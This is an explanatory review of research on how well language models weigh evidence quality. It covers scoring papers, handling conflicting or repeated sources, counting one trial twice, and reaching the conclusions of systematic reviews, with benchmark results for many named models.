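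The models' scores correlated with the reference scores, and medium-sized open models did about as well as the larger commercial ones. In all 16 comparisons, averaging five scores for the same paper gave a higher correlation than using a single score. Models trained to reason step by step had no clear advantage.

The assessment's organisers deleted the scores for individual papers, so the researchers used the average score of each paper's department as its reference score. This probably makes the correlations look weaker than they are. As a second reference, Thelwall personally scored all 2,780 papers, despite not being an expert in any of the six fields.

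Agreement on exact ratings is much worse. Thelwall and Mohammadi cite an earlier test on 15,000 biomedical articles that found a kappa of 0.059 against a proxy for quality. If the articles were evenly divided among three ratings, that would mean 37% were rated correctly, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

*Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast using recommendations from H1 Connect, a service where experts pick out notable biomedical papers. Models were more than 80% accurate at separating papers that at least three experts had recommended from papers that none had. But they were less than 50% accurate at sorting recommended papers into "good", "very good" and "excellent", where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

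The first task was easier partly because it left out papers with one or two recommendations, which are the hardest to classify. The second was hard partly because each rating came from a single expert, and another expert might have chosen differently. The second task also used 15,000 articles, and the researchers mention an earlier pilot of their own, so the low kappa may come from much the same data.

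### Why a good correlation can mislead about one paper

If a model's scores and experts' scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the model will put two randomly chosen papers in the same order as the experts about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. Knowing the model's score narrows the likely range of a paper's expert score by only 13% (1 − √(1 − 0.5²)).

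Errors in the scores partly cancel out when averaged over many papers. If the errors are independent, the error in the average score for 100 papers is typically a tenth as large as the error in the score for one. The scores can therefore be useful for comparing large groups of papers, but someone asking a chatbot about magnesium may be relying on one paper.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores are right. A model could give every paper between 3.0 and 3.3 stars and still rank them fairly well. The models that Thelwall and Mohammadi tested never gave one star and rarely gave two, so a reader would learn little from a three-star score about whether the paper was weak.

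Even if a model's scores matched the experts' perfectly, they wouldn't measure the quality of evidence alone, because the scale also includes originality and importance. A careful repeat of the magnesium trial might lose points for being unoriginal, although it would add a great deal to the evidence.

### The research or the writing?

Models that score abstracts may be responding partly to how well the authors present their work. Thelwall and Mohammadi warn that a model could favour one department's papers because of their writing style. Averaging won't remove this bias, since it affects all of the department's papers in the same way. Thelwall and Mohammadi also cite earlier research in which giving models the full text produced about the same correlations as the abstract alone. If the models were judging the methods closely, the extra detail should probably have raised the correlations.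 In an experiment with spin, Yun and colleagues also found that models rate a treatment more highly when the abstract presents the results more favourably.

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues analysed 299 replications in *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science* and found that a paper's language helped predict whether it would replicate, even after they accounted for its design, results and authors. A model that responds to wording may therefore be using useful information.

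Authors can change their wording far more easily than their methods. Holtdirk and colleagues worry that researchers will learn to write papers that pass automated checks without improving the analysis. An author could ask a chatbot to rewrite an abstract in the style of papers that replicate, and the same weak study might get a better score.

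## When sources conflict, do models give more weight to the better evidence?

Some models give more weight to the better evidence, but others ignore differences in reliability that they can identify. In an October 2026 test of 13 models, several could nearly always tell which of two sources had been right more often. One of them sided with that source every time, but the track record made no difference to another's answers. Many models also give a claim more weight when they read it twice, even if both copies come from the same source.

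Suppose a chatbot finds two studies of magnesium and sleep. A randomised trial of 400 people found no benefit, and a supplement shop's survey of 40 customers found a large one. If a user asks which study is stronger, the chatbot picks the trial, but that judgement may still have no effect on its other answers. To find out, a researcher can ask whether magnesium works, then swap the results, so that the trial found the benefit and the survey found none, and ask again. A chatbot that answers "yes" both times isn't basing its answer on which study is stronger.

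Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed this gap with spin in abstracts, which it could detect but was still swayed by. (Tayebi Arasteh looked for a different gap, between the information in a model's activations and the grade it states.)

### Which web pages convinced older models

An early test, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), used contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and real web pages that argued for "yes" or "no". Five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, read one passage from each side and had to choose an answer.

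A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model's answer agreed with it. Suppose a page claiming that magnesium works is paired with each of five pages that deny it, once in each order. That makes ten contests, and if the model's answer agrees with the first page in seven of them, that page's win rate is 70%.

For every model except GPT-4, the passages whose content most closely matched the question won most often. How hard a passage was to read made no difference. Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral didn't raise the win rate and sometimes lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when the edit added an opening line stating that the text was about the question.

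Ignoring the added references wasn't clearly a mistake, because there was no new research behind them. The effect of the opening line is more worrying, since that line added no evidence. The passages also came without web addresses or publication dates, so the models had little basis for judging who had written them.

The team also asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was from 1 to 5. These ratings had little to do with which passages the models followed in their answers. All five models are now long out of date, but later studies have found similar mismatches between what models say about sources and how they use them.

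### Swapping two sources' track records

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) more clearly separates recognizing the better evidence from using it. It uses 500 fictional scenarios, each with a disputed fact, such as whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One observer reports the upper cabinet (answer A) and another the lower one (answer B). The prompt also gives each observer's track record. Seven of one observer's last eight reports were correct, compared with four of the other's last eight.

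In one request, the model had to say which observer had the better record. In a separate request, with no access to its earlier answer, it had to say which location the evidence supported better. The researchers then exchanged the two track records, left everything else the same and asked again. They measured the effect of the swap as

effect = (share choosing B when B's source has the better record) − (share choosing B when A's source has it)

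Suppose a model chooses B in 240 of 300 scenarios when the observer reporting B has the better record, and in 60 of 300 when the observer reporting A has the better record. The effect is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. A model that always chose B would score 0, and so would one that always chose the last report.

The researchers measured the influence of other features in the same way, by changing one and counting how many more or fewer answers went to B. These are the results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

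| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of track record | Effect of evidence quality | Effect of independence | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 | 3 | 9 | −44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 9 | 70 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 | 9 | 55 | −2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 7 | 27 | 1 |
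| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

All effects are in percentage points. For text order, a negative number means the model favoured the report that came last in the prompt.

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol identified the better observer about equally well, but swapping the records changed GPT-6 Sol's answer in all 300 scenarios and Qwen3.8-27B's in none.

A model can also use one kind of information well and neglect another. GPT-5.4 almost ignored observers' track records but responded strongly to whether two reports came from separate original records or the same one. A report's position in the prompt influenced Qwen3.5-27B far more than the observer's track record did, the reverse of how a careful reader would weigh them.

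Evidence quality had little influence on any of the 13 models, with a maximum effect of 15 points. However, "quality" here meant whether a photograph or log showed the binder's full label or only part of it, so the result provides little evidence about how models would weigh a well-run trial against a badly run one.

GPT-6 Sol's score of 1 for independence is also less bad than it looks. In the scenarios behind that column, better track records alone made it choose B 94.3 points more often. Since the effects can't total more than 100 points, no other feature could have an average effect above 5.7. In a simpler comparison, GPT-6 Sol's answers changed by 42 points depending on whether two messengers passed on the same record or two separate ones.

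These effects don't measure accuracy, because the researchers set no correct answer for the disputed scenarios. A large effect shows only that a model's answers depend on a feature. Siding with the better observer does seem sensible here. If the track records are a fair guide, a source that is right seven times in eight favours its answer by odds of 7 to 1, while one that is right half the time gives no evidence either way. But eight reports are a short record, and a model that always picks the better observer may still be far too confident or not confident enough in its answers.

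All seven models in the table answered correctly at least 96% of the time when a trusted record settled where the binder was. They differed only when they had to weigh conflicting reports.

Two details weaken the contrast between the models. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models without step-by-step reasoning and the commercial models with default settings, so part of the gap may come from reasoning rather than from the models themselves. The 99.5% figure also overstates Qwen3.8-27B's recognition, because when both observers had the same record, the model correctly called them equal no more than 3% of the time.

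### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models rely more on sources' track records. Just before the final question, they added one of four texts: irrelevant material, a restatement of the relevant facts in prose, the same facts organised by source, or the organised facts plus a rule for weighing them. The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, and not to count repeated reports as independent or decide by the order of the text.

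The two larger models responded strongly. These effects, again in percentage points, come from all 500 scenarios, and the ones for text order ignore direction:

| Added text | Qwen3.5-27B: track record | Qwen3.5-27B: text order | Qwen3.6-27B: track record | Qwen3.6-27B: text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 42 | 5 | 27 |
| Irrelevant material | 0 | 16 | 1 | 12 |
| Facts in prose | 26 | 7 | 14 | 3 |
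| Facts organised by source | 25 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Organised facts and rule | 64 | 2 | 65 | 1 |

Repeating the facts close to the question gave them some influence, even though they were already in the prompt. The rule added another 39 to 47 points. Organising the facts by source made little difference to how much the models used track records.

The rule's success is not very surprising, because it named the features the researchers were measuring. Even with the rule, both models responded less to track records than GPT-6 Sol did without it. Irrelevant material alone also cut the effect of text order by more than half, so a model that depends less on order isn't necessarily weighing the evidence better.

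The smallest of the three models, Qwen3.5-9B, never changed its answers by more than 0.6 points in response to track records, whatever the researchers added. The rule did make it respond more to whether reports came from separate records, raising that effect from 36 to 58 points. So an instruction that works for one model, or for one sign of quality, may not work for another.

### Tests with a right answer

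When a test has a known answer, researchers can also check whether a model gives evidence the right weight. Igoe and colleagues showed a model one experimental result at a time, recorded how much each result changed the model's stated odds on their biological hypotheses, and compared those changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true.

They summarised the comparison in a score that is 1 if the changes are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. Every model they tested scored below 1, and the lowest score was 0.13, for Qwen3-30B without reasoning. If that model raises its probability from 50% to 80%, it multiplies the odds by 4. With a score of 0.13, the evidence would justify multiplying them by only about 1.2 (4^0.13), which gives a probability of about 54%.

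Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also overreacted, though to a lesser degree. However, all the models usually became more confident after supporting results and less confident after contrary ones.

The models were worse at judging which results mattered most. For questions about how a drug affects a gene, biologists had ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. All the models gave too little weight to results for other drugs that work the same way. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries across the whole genome than to specific measurements, even though the summaries are only indirectly relevant. Training a version of Qwen3 to state accurate probabilities raised its score from 0.13 to 0.89, so the overreaction doesn't seem to be unavoidable in language models.

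In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models a written summary and a series of numbers that pointed to opposite forecasts, only one of which was right. In some cases, the wrong source was visibly unreliable, either because the summary came with a note that its underlying observations were incomplete or corrupted, or because half of the numbers were missing. In others, the wrong source was older.

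The models followed the newer source more consistently than they followed the reliable one. They were generally more accurate when the correct source came last in the prompt. But in the test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last report while Qwen3.5-9B favoured the first by 21 points, so putting the best evidence in a particular place isn't a dependable fix.

Asking a model to grade its sources before answering may not help much either. *ConflictScore* (2026) had gpt-oss-20b assess the trustworthiness of each document before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. This was only a preliminary experiment with one model, but it fits the pattern that models' judgments about quality barely affect their answers.

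### Repetition can outweigh a better source

A supplement company's press release for magnesium may appear on a dozen websites with only small changes. A chatbot that searches for magnesium could then find twelve pages that praise it and one, from a health agency, that doesn't.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether repetition can overcome a model's preference for official sources. They gave 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families two tables of facts about an invented person, place or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and came from different kinds of source. Because everything was invented, the models couldn't rely on memory.

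The models tended to favour government agencies most, then newspapers, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. All 13 favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. This ranking is reasonable for a date of birth, which a civil registry should have on record, but it is a poor substitute for judging the quality of a study.

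The researchers then set one government table against a claim from social media that had extra support or appeared more than once:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| One table crediting two users | 6 points |
| Two identical tables crediting different users | 34 points |
| Two identical tables crediting the same user | 30 points |

A claim should gain some weight when a second person makes it and none when the same person's claim is repeated, but the models responded much more to repetition. Naming a second user shifted their preference by 6 points, and they still favoured the government source. Printing one user's table twice shifted it by 30 points, and all 13 models then favoured the social media claim.

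Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and asked it to consider credibility. When government and social media sources disagreed, the combination cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7.

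The models were also asked directly which kinds of source were more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one source as more credible but favoured the other when the two conflicted. These contradictions often involved characteristics such as a person's age, for which the models' original preferences were weak.

The main limitation is that the models had to answer immediately with a single letter, so they couldn't reason first or point out that the sources conflicted. The models were also fairly old. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar repetition test on newer models, and the results varied widely. Repeating a report made Claude Opus 4.7 choose the report's answer 17 points more often, barely affected GPT-5.4, and made GPT-6 Sol choose that answer 23 points less often. The decrease is also hard to justify, because a second copy of a report should not change the evidence.

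### Ten pages or one page ten times

Repeated claims online are usually paraphrases rather than exact copies, which makes them harder to spot. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied these paraphrases with GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contentious questions and 15,058 web pages. Four models first answered without any documents. Naphade then gave them up to ten documents that argued against their answer, using either different pages or paraphrases of a single page.

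| Model | Changed its answer after different pages | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 64% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 68% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 74% |

All four models changed their answers more often when they read several paraphrases of one argument than when they read several different arguments. But when different pages did change an answer, it took fewer of them, about 1.4 on average for Gemini 2.5, compared with 2.2 paraphrases. The higher rate of changed answers therefore doesn't mean that a paraphrase was always more persuasive than a new page.

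The comparison also has a possible confounder. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the argument clearer than it was on the original page. Three quarters of the pages in the collection had weak evidence according to an automated rating, so a set of different pages probably included some poor arguments.

Repetition swayed models less when they had already seen one page on each side of the question. Different pages then influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, although some smaller models still gave paraphrases more weight in some cases. A search tool that looks for opposing evidence might therefore reduce the problem as well as giving a more balanced answer. Removing near-duplicates before the model reads them would be a more direct solution.

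Asking the model which document convinced it is unlikely to reveal the problem. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find which one most influenced Llama 3.1 70B's answer. The model named that document for only 26% of questions. With about nine documents per question, a random guess would be right roughly 11% of the time.

### Counting one trial twice

Scientific papers can repeat the same evidence without sharing any sentences. A large trial often produces a main report, followed by papers on side effects, particular groups of patients or longer-term results. The later papers can add useful detail, but they describe the same participants. Counting a second report of the same study as independent support is called over-crediting.

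Counting the same trial twice can change a conclusion, as the four magnesium trials from the GRADE example show. Together they had 600 participants and gave a risk ratio of 0.75 for starting sleeping pills, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 1.07. Suppose each trial also published a follow-up paper with the same result, and a model counted these as four more trials. The standard error would shrink by a factor of √2, and the interval would narrow to between 0.58 and 0.96, making the result statistically significant without any new data.

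In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat a second report of the same trial as independent evidence. One example is the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first sees the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then add either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

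When researchers showed GPT-5.5 both ARISE and a later report from the original trial and asked which was independent, it correctly chose ARISE in all ten calls. It also chose correctly in all ten calls for an asthma drug and all ten for a kidney disease treatment. In separate calls, the researchers added only the later report from the original trial and asked GPT-5.5 to assess the claim. For each of the three treatments, it labelled that report as independent corroboration in all five calls.

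GPT-5.5 handled simpler repetition correctly. In all 45 control calls, where the researchers added either an exact copy or nothing, it correctly registered no new evidence.

The team then tried an instruction to group reports by study before judging the evidence, using two further sets of trials on HIV treatment and lung cancer. The table shows how often each model over-credited the second report, without and with the instruction:

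| Model | HIV: without | HIV: with | Lung cancer: without | Lung cancer: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | No valid answers | No valid answers | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | No valid answers |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With the instruction, GPT-5.5 stopped over-crediting in both sets and still credited reports from separate trials in every call. The instruction had no effect on Qwen3-4B or Gemma 3 4B.

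The study covers only 14 clinical topics, and just five of them isolate the question of whether two reports come from the same trial. Calling a model five times with the same input shows whether it is consistent, but doesn't add new cases. Even if the first three topics had been a random sample, three failures out of three would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 29%.

Prompt wording may also explain part of the gap. The recognition prompt defined independent evidence and excluded other papers on the same trial. The prompt for assessing the claim called for an "independent corroboration" label without defining it, so GPT-5.5 may have used the label for any additional paper that agreed with the claim.

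Another experiment by Krishna and colleagues supports this explanation. For the kidney disease treatment, they told GPT-5.5 that further reports from one trial can add detail but not independent support, and it no longer made the mistake in any of five calls. Qwen3-4B was given the same rule and still made the mistake every time.

Someone asking a chatbot about a migraine drug is unlikely to explain this rule. Developers could build it into a research tool, but the tool would also need to identify which papers report on the same trial. In the successful grouping test, the prompt included trial registration numbers and a label for each study. Two news articles about the same trial may include neither, and the researchers have not yet tested whether models can make the connection without them.

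## Do conclusions drawn from several studies reflect how good the studies are?

When language models from 2025 and earlier read the studies behind a systematic review, they often relied too heavily on weak ones. The best of 25 models reached the reviewers' conclusion 62% of the time, and the models did worst when the reviewers had found the evidence too weak to settle the question. But models also lost marks for bad arithmetic and small differences in wording, so the scores only roughly measure how well they weigh study quality.

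### How MedEvidence turns reviews into questions

The 62% comes from MedEvidence, the benchmark that Polzak and colleagues built from 100 Cochrane reviews. The first version of their paper, from May 2025, covered 24 models. The final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, added OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

The team chose reviews with no more than 12 included studies, all with abstracts in PubMed, and wrote 284 questions in the same form. For the four magnesium trials, the question would be whether the use of sleeping pills is higher, lower or the same with magnesium than without it. The model receives the full text of each study if it is freely available and the abstract if not. It then picks one of five answers, and the correct one depends on how the reviewers worded their conclusion:

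| What the review concludes | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Magnesium increases, or may increase, the use of sleeping pills. | Higher |
| Magnesium reduces, or may reduce, the use of sleeping pills. | Lower |
| There was no significant difference. | No difference |
| The evidence is too uncertain to judge the effect. | Uncertain effect |
| No study had enough data on sleeping pills. | Insufficient data |

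The team kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis.

Under these rules, "may reduce" and "reduces" lead to the same answer, although reviewers often write "may" because the certainty of the evidence is low. A model that ignored quality could still get those questions right. The team also discarded conclusions where reviewers reported an effect but said they were very uncertain about it. Scepticism therefore matters mostly for the "uncertain effect" questions and some of the "insufficient data" ones.

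### How the models did

DeepSeek V3 scored 62.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. All the main accuracy figures are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests the team scored 250 questions rather than all 284. The margin of error is about six percentage points.

Three clinicians who weren't involved in the project each answered 20 questions from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question. They averaged 71.7%, and the best score was 75%. With only 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 75% is about 53% to 89%, so this doesn't establish that clinicians beat the best model. A stronger hint is that at least one clinician was right on every question they were given, while all the models got the same 53 benchmark questions wrong.

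The models were most accurate when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and least accurate when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference". For the magnesium trials, whose results are compatible with a large benefit or slight harm, answering "no difference" would treat a lack of evidence as evidence that magnesium doesn't work.

The models' accuracy also rose with the GRADE certainty the reviewers had assigned. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, aren't sceptical of low-quality findings. But the experts in that comparison are the reviewers, whose answers are correct by definition. The three clinicians answered too few questions to show whether they also did worse when certainty was low.

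DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when each study, taken alone, supported the review's answer, and 41% of the time when none did. This result is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also labeled which answer each study supported. Two clinicians who checked a sample agreed with its labels 74% of the time.

Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with little improvement beyond that. Extra medical training didn't help, though much of the medical models' shortfall seems to come from long inputs and badly formatted answers. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, scored 60% on questions that had only abstracts, the same as the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B. When all the sources were full papers, HuatuoGPT scored 3% and Llama scored 38%.

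Accuracy fell as the input got longer, except for models with more than 100 billion parameters. The best models usually did better with full papers than with their abstracts, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 points. This makes sense because abstracts often leave out details that would lower a reviewer's confidence.

Telling models to grade the evidence first didn't solve the problem. In one version of the test, they had to summarise each study's design and participants and assign it a level of evidence before answering. DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%, and models still did better when the certainty of the evidence was higher. This may be partly because the grading scale ranks studies mainly by design, so it does little to separate a good randomised trial from a bad one.

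### Three problems with one trial

One of the questions that every model got wrong was whether daily testing of children and staff who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19 at school leads to more or fewer infections than isolating them for ten days. The only source was one trial, and the correct answer was "uncertain effect".

DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It reported that the infection rate with daily testing was 0.96 times the rate with isolation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.22, and that the difference was not significant. It had the full paper, but its answer overlooked three problems:

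| Problem | What a careful reader would notice |
|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | The question asks about all infections, but 0.96 covers only people with symptoms. |
| Imprecision | The interval runs from 25% fewer infections to 22% more. |
| Missing data | Test results for staff came from only 76% of the isolation schools and 83% of the testing schools. |

The model even quoted the interval, but used it only to decide whether the result was significant.

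DeepSeek R1 made a simpler mistake about doxepin, a drug tested in people with Parkinson's disease and insomnia. It answered that doxepin reduces fatigue, citing a p-value of 0.02, but the reviewers had decided that 12 patients were too few to tell. Their wording made "insufficient data" the correct answer, so a model that replied "uncertain effect" because the trial was small would also have been marked wrong.

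The models sometimes spotted this kind of weakness. In a trial of 87 infants, two in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. Only DeepSeek V3 pointed out that the trial was small and had few cases, and correctly answered "uncertain effect".

### When the mistake is arithmetic or too much doubt

Many models counted how many studies were significant instead of pooling their results, an error that has little to do with trusting weak studies. For example, three trials compared two ways for untrained bystanders to give CPR. None found a significant difference in survival, and one model concluded that there was no difference. When pooled, the trials gave a risk ratio of 1.21 in favour of continuous chest compressions (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

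The same habit can make a model too doubtful. Two trials tested whether donepezil improved thinking in people with multiple sclerosis, as judged by their doctors. Both results favoured the drug, with p-values of 0.036 and 0.097. DeepSeek R1 called them conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". But two results in the same direction are stronger together than either is alone. A rough way to combine them is to convert each p-value to a z-score, its distance from zero in standard errors, and give the two trials equal weight:

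z = (2.10 + 1.66) / √2 = 2.66

That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008. The reviewers' own pooled analysis also found a significant benefit.

In other cases, "uncertain effect" was a reasonable answer. Three trials compared an implanted heart device with drugs for preventing strokes. None found a significant benefit in its main analysis, but one did when the researchers looked only at people who had followed the treatment plan, or grouped people by the treatment they had received. The reviewers reported no difference, so DeepSeek V3 lost the point for answering "uncertain effect". Another review team might have called the effect uncertain based on the same trials.

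### Weighing the studies or knowing the answer?

A model could also match a review because it remembers the review. To check this, Polzak and colleagues asked five models the same questions without giving them any studies:

| Model | With the studies | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.4% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs) | 58.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.4% | 42.8% |
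| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.8% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 36.8% | 11.6% |

"No difference" is the correct answer to about a third of the questions, so a model that always gave it would do about as well as DeepSeek V3 did from memory. So the models did use the studies, and most of their success on MedEvidence probably doesn't come from remembering the reviews.

Memory matters much more when a chatbot answers without reading anything. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions that GPT-4o had written from 8,533 Cochrane abstracts and two kinds of medical guideline. The guidelines were either structured lists of recommendations from the American Heart Association, with standard ratings for their strength and evidence, or ordinary prose.

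GPT-4o-mini correctly judged 94% of the structured recommendations, 60.3% of the reviews and 56.3% of the prose guidelines. GPT-5 reached 67.8% on the reviews. The scores for recommendations and reviews are hard to compare because the tasks were different. For each recommendation, the model only had to judge whether evidence supported it, and published recommendations usually have some support. For the reviews, the correct answer was "yes" 61% of the time, so always answering "yes" would have slightly beaten GPT-4o-mini.

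GPT-4o-mini also rated the evidence behind the recommendations from 1 to 5. Recommendations based on several randomised trials scored about 4.1 or 4.2, and those based on limited data or expert opinion scored 3.6 to 3.8. The model ranked the two groups in the right order, but someone who saw only a 3.7 might think the evidence was fairly good.

Both models did better on often-cited reviews. GPT-5 was right about 59% of reviews with fewer than 10 citations and 79% of those with more than 100. Wang and Chen report that each doubling of citations goes with about 30% higher odds of a correct answer, but the increase is closer to 22% if their analysis used natural logarithms, as is usual. Models have probably read more about famous reviews, which could explain the pattern. Reviews with clear positive findings may also attract more citations, and the models were best at "yes" questions. Neither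 explanation requires a model to judge how good the studies are.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 extra text for 500 questions it had got wrong. It answered 79% correctly when given the review's own abstract, which usually states the conclusion. It answered 23% correctly when given up to three other relevant abstracts from PubMed, which is closer to what a search tool might find, and 10% when given random abstracts.

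Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked models to write a conclusion instead of choosing one. They used 81 published meta-analyses, and three models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 for how well it matched the original. One of the three, o4-mini, was also one of the models tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a search tool had the highest average score, 3.17. A score of 3 means the main finding is right but details are missing.

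The table compares three other conditions. In the first, the models saw only the title of the meta-analysis and reasoned step by step. In the second, they read the abstracts of the studies in the meta-analysis. In the third, they read those abstracts after another model had rewritten them to reverse the findings.

| Model | Title only | Real abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
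| o4-mini | 2.70 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.17 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.98 |

Reading the studies raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by only 0.26 points and o4-mini's by 0.09. When either model's conclusion matches the published one, that is weak evidence that the model weighed the studies, because it could match the conclusion nearly as well from the title alone. MedGemma, which has extra medical training, did better than Gemma when both had only the title, but the difference was small once both had the abstracts.

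MedMeta is also a poor test of scepticism because of how Ha and colleagues selected the meta-analyses. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate whether a reader could infer each conclusion from the abstracts, and kept only those that averaged more than 4 out of 5. This probably removed many cases in which the reviewers had distrusted the abstracts' claims.

The low scores with reversed abstracts mean that the models followed the false findings. Ha and colleagues describe this as a failure to reject misinformation. But the rewritten abstracts were meant to be medically plausible, and the prompt told the models to rely strictly on the text provided, without outside knowledge, so a model that rejected the findings would have disobeyed its instructions.

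### Trials of ladders and cocaine

Much less plausible evidence produced similar results. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 MedEvidence questions and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. For example, a trial of starting HIV drugs on the day of diagnosis could become a trial of a ladder.

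The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. When shown no studies, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the fake treatments. When shown the altered studies, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatments.

Another prompt included instructions to question whether the evidence was plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if it wasn't. Even then, each model answered "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often for the fake treatments than for the real ones, on average.

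The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the problem. One response did question an article because cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment. Another suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, absorbable material. A third simply included a plan to calculate the percentage for "the ladder arm".

Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models: having another model flag implausible evidence, and asking the small models to answer from memory before reading the studies. Both remedies made the small models slightly more cautious, but they still tended to accept the evidence.

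This doesn't show how models treat real studies that are merely weak, because the team left out every question whose correct answer was "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The question is also slightly ambiguous. If it means "What do these studies report?", "higher" can be the right answer even for a ladder.

### Should a model follow its sources or doubt them?

Reporting sources faithfully can conflict with being sceptical of them. Developers want models to rely on their sources rather than memory, partly because models working from memory invent references and miss recent research. But a model that always repeats its sources' claims will also repeat claims from bad sources.

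In a trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a significant result is 16 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. Someone who starts out thinking that magnesium has a 50% chance of helping should raise that to 94% after one such result. If they start out giving a ladder a 1 in 10,000 chance of treating HIV, the same result should raise that only to about 0.16%, and they should still think an error in the paper is far more likely than a real effect.

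A model that discounts every surprising result will reject some true ones. A model trained in the spring of 2020 might have learned from many enthusiastic claims about hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment. When the RECOVERY trial found no reduction in deaths, that model should have relied on the trial rather than its training data.

One solution is to treat what the studies found and whether it makes sense as separate questions. A chatbot can accurately report that three trials found a benefit from a ladder, then add that this makes no sense and that the text may be corrupted. It can't add this if it must answer with a single label such as "higher", but Mo and colleagues also let the models answer freely, and the results were much the same.

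The conflict is also less severe for the kind of scepticism that matters most in ordinary reviews. A model needs outside knowledge to recognise that a ladder can't treat HIV, but it can notice that a trial had 12 patients, or lacked data from a quarter of its schools, just by reading carefully and knowing something about why that matters. It can therefore be completely faithful to the doxepin paper and still say that the paper proves very little.

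### Do newer models do better?

There appear to be no published results for 2026 models on any of these four tests. Even some newer studies use old models. For example, *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (August 2026) tested how well GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro combine evidence from many documents.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) covers newer models. Experts rated sources from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, higher for quality than those from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a tool that chooses good sources can still give too much weight to the weakest ones.

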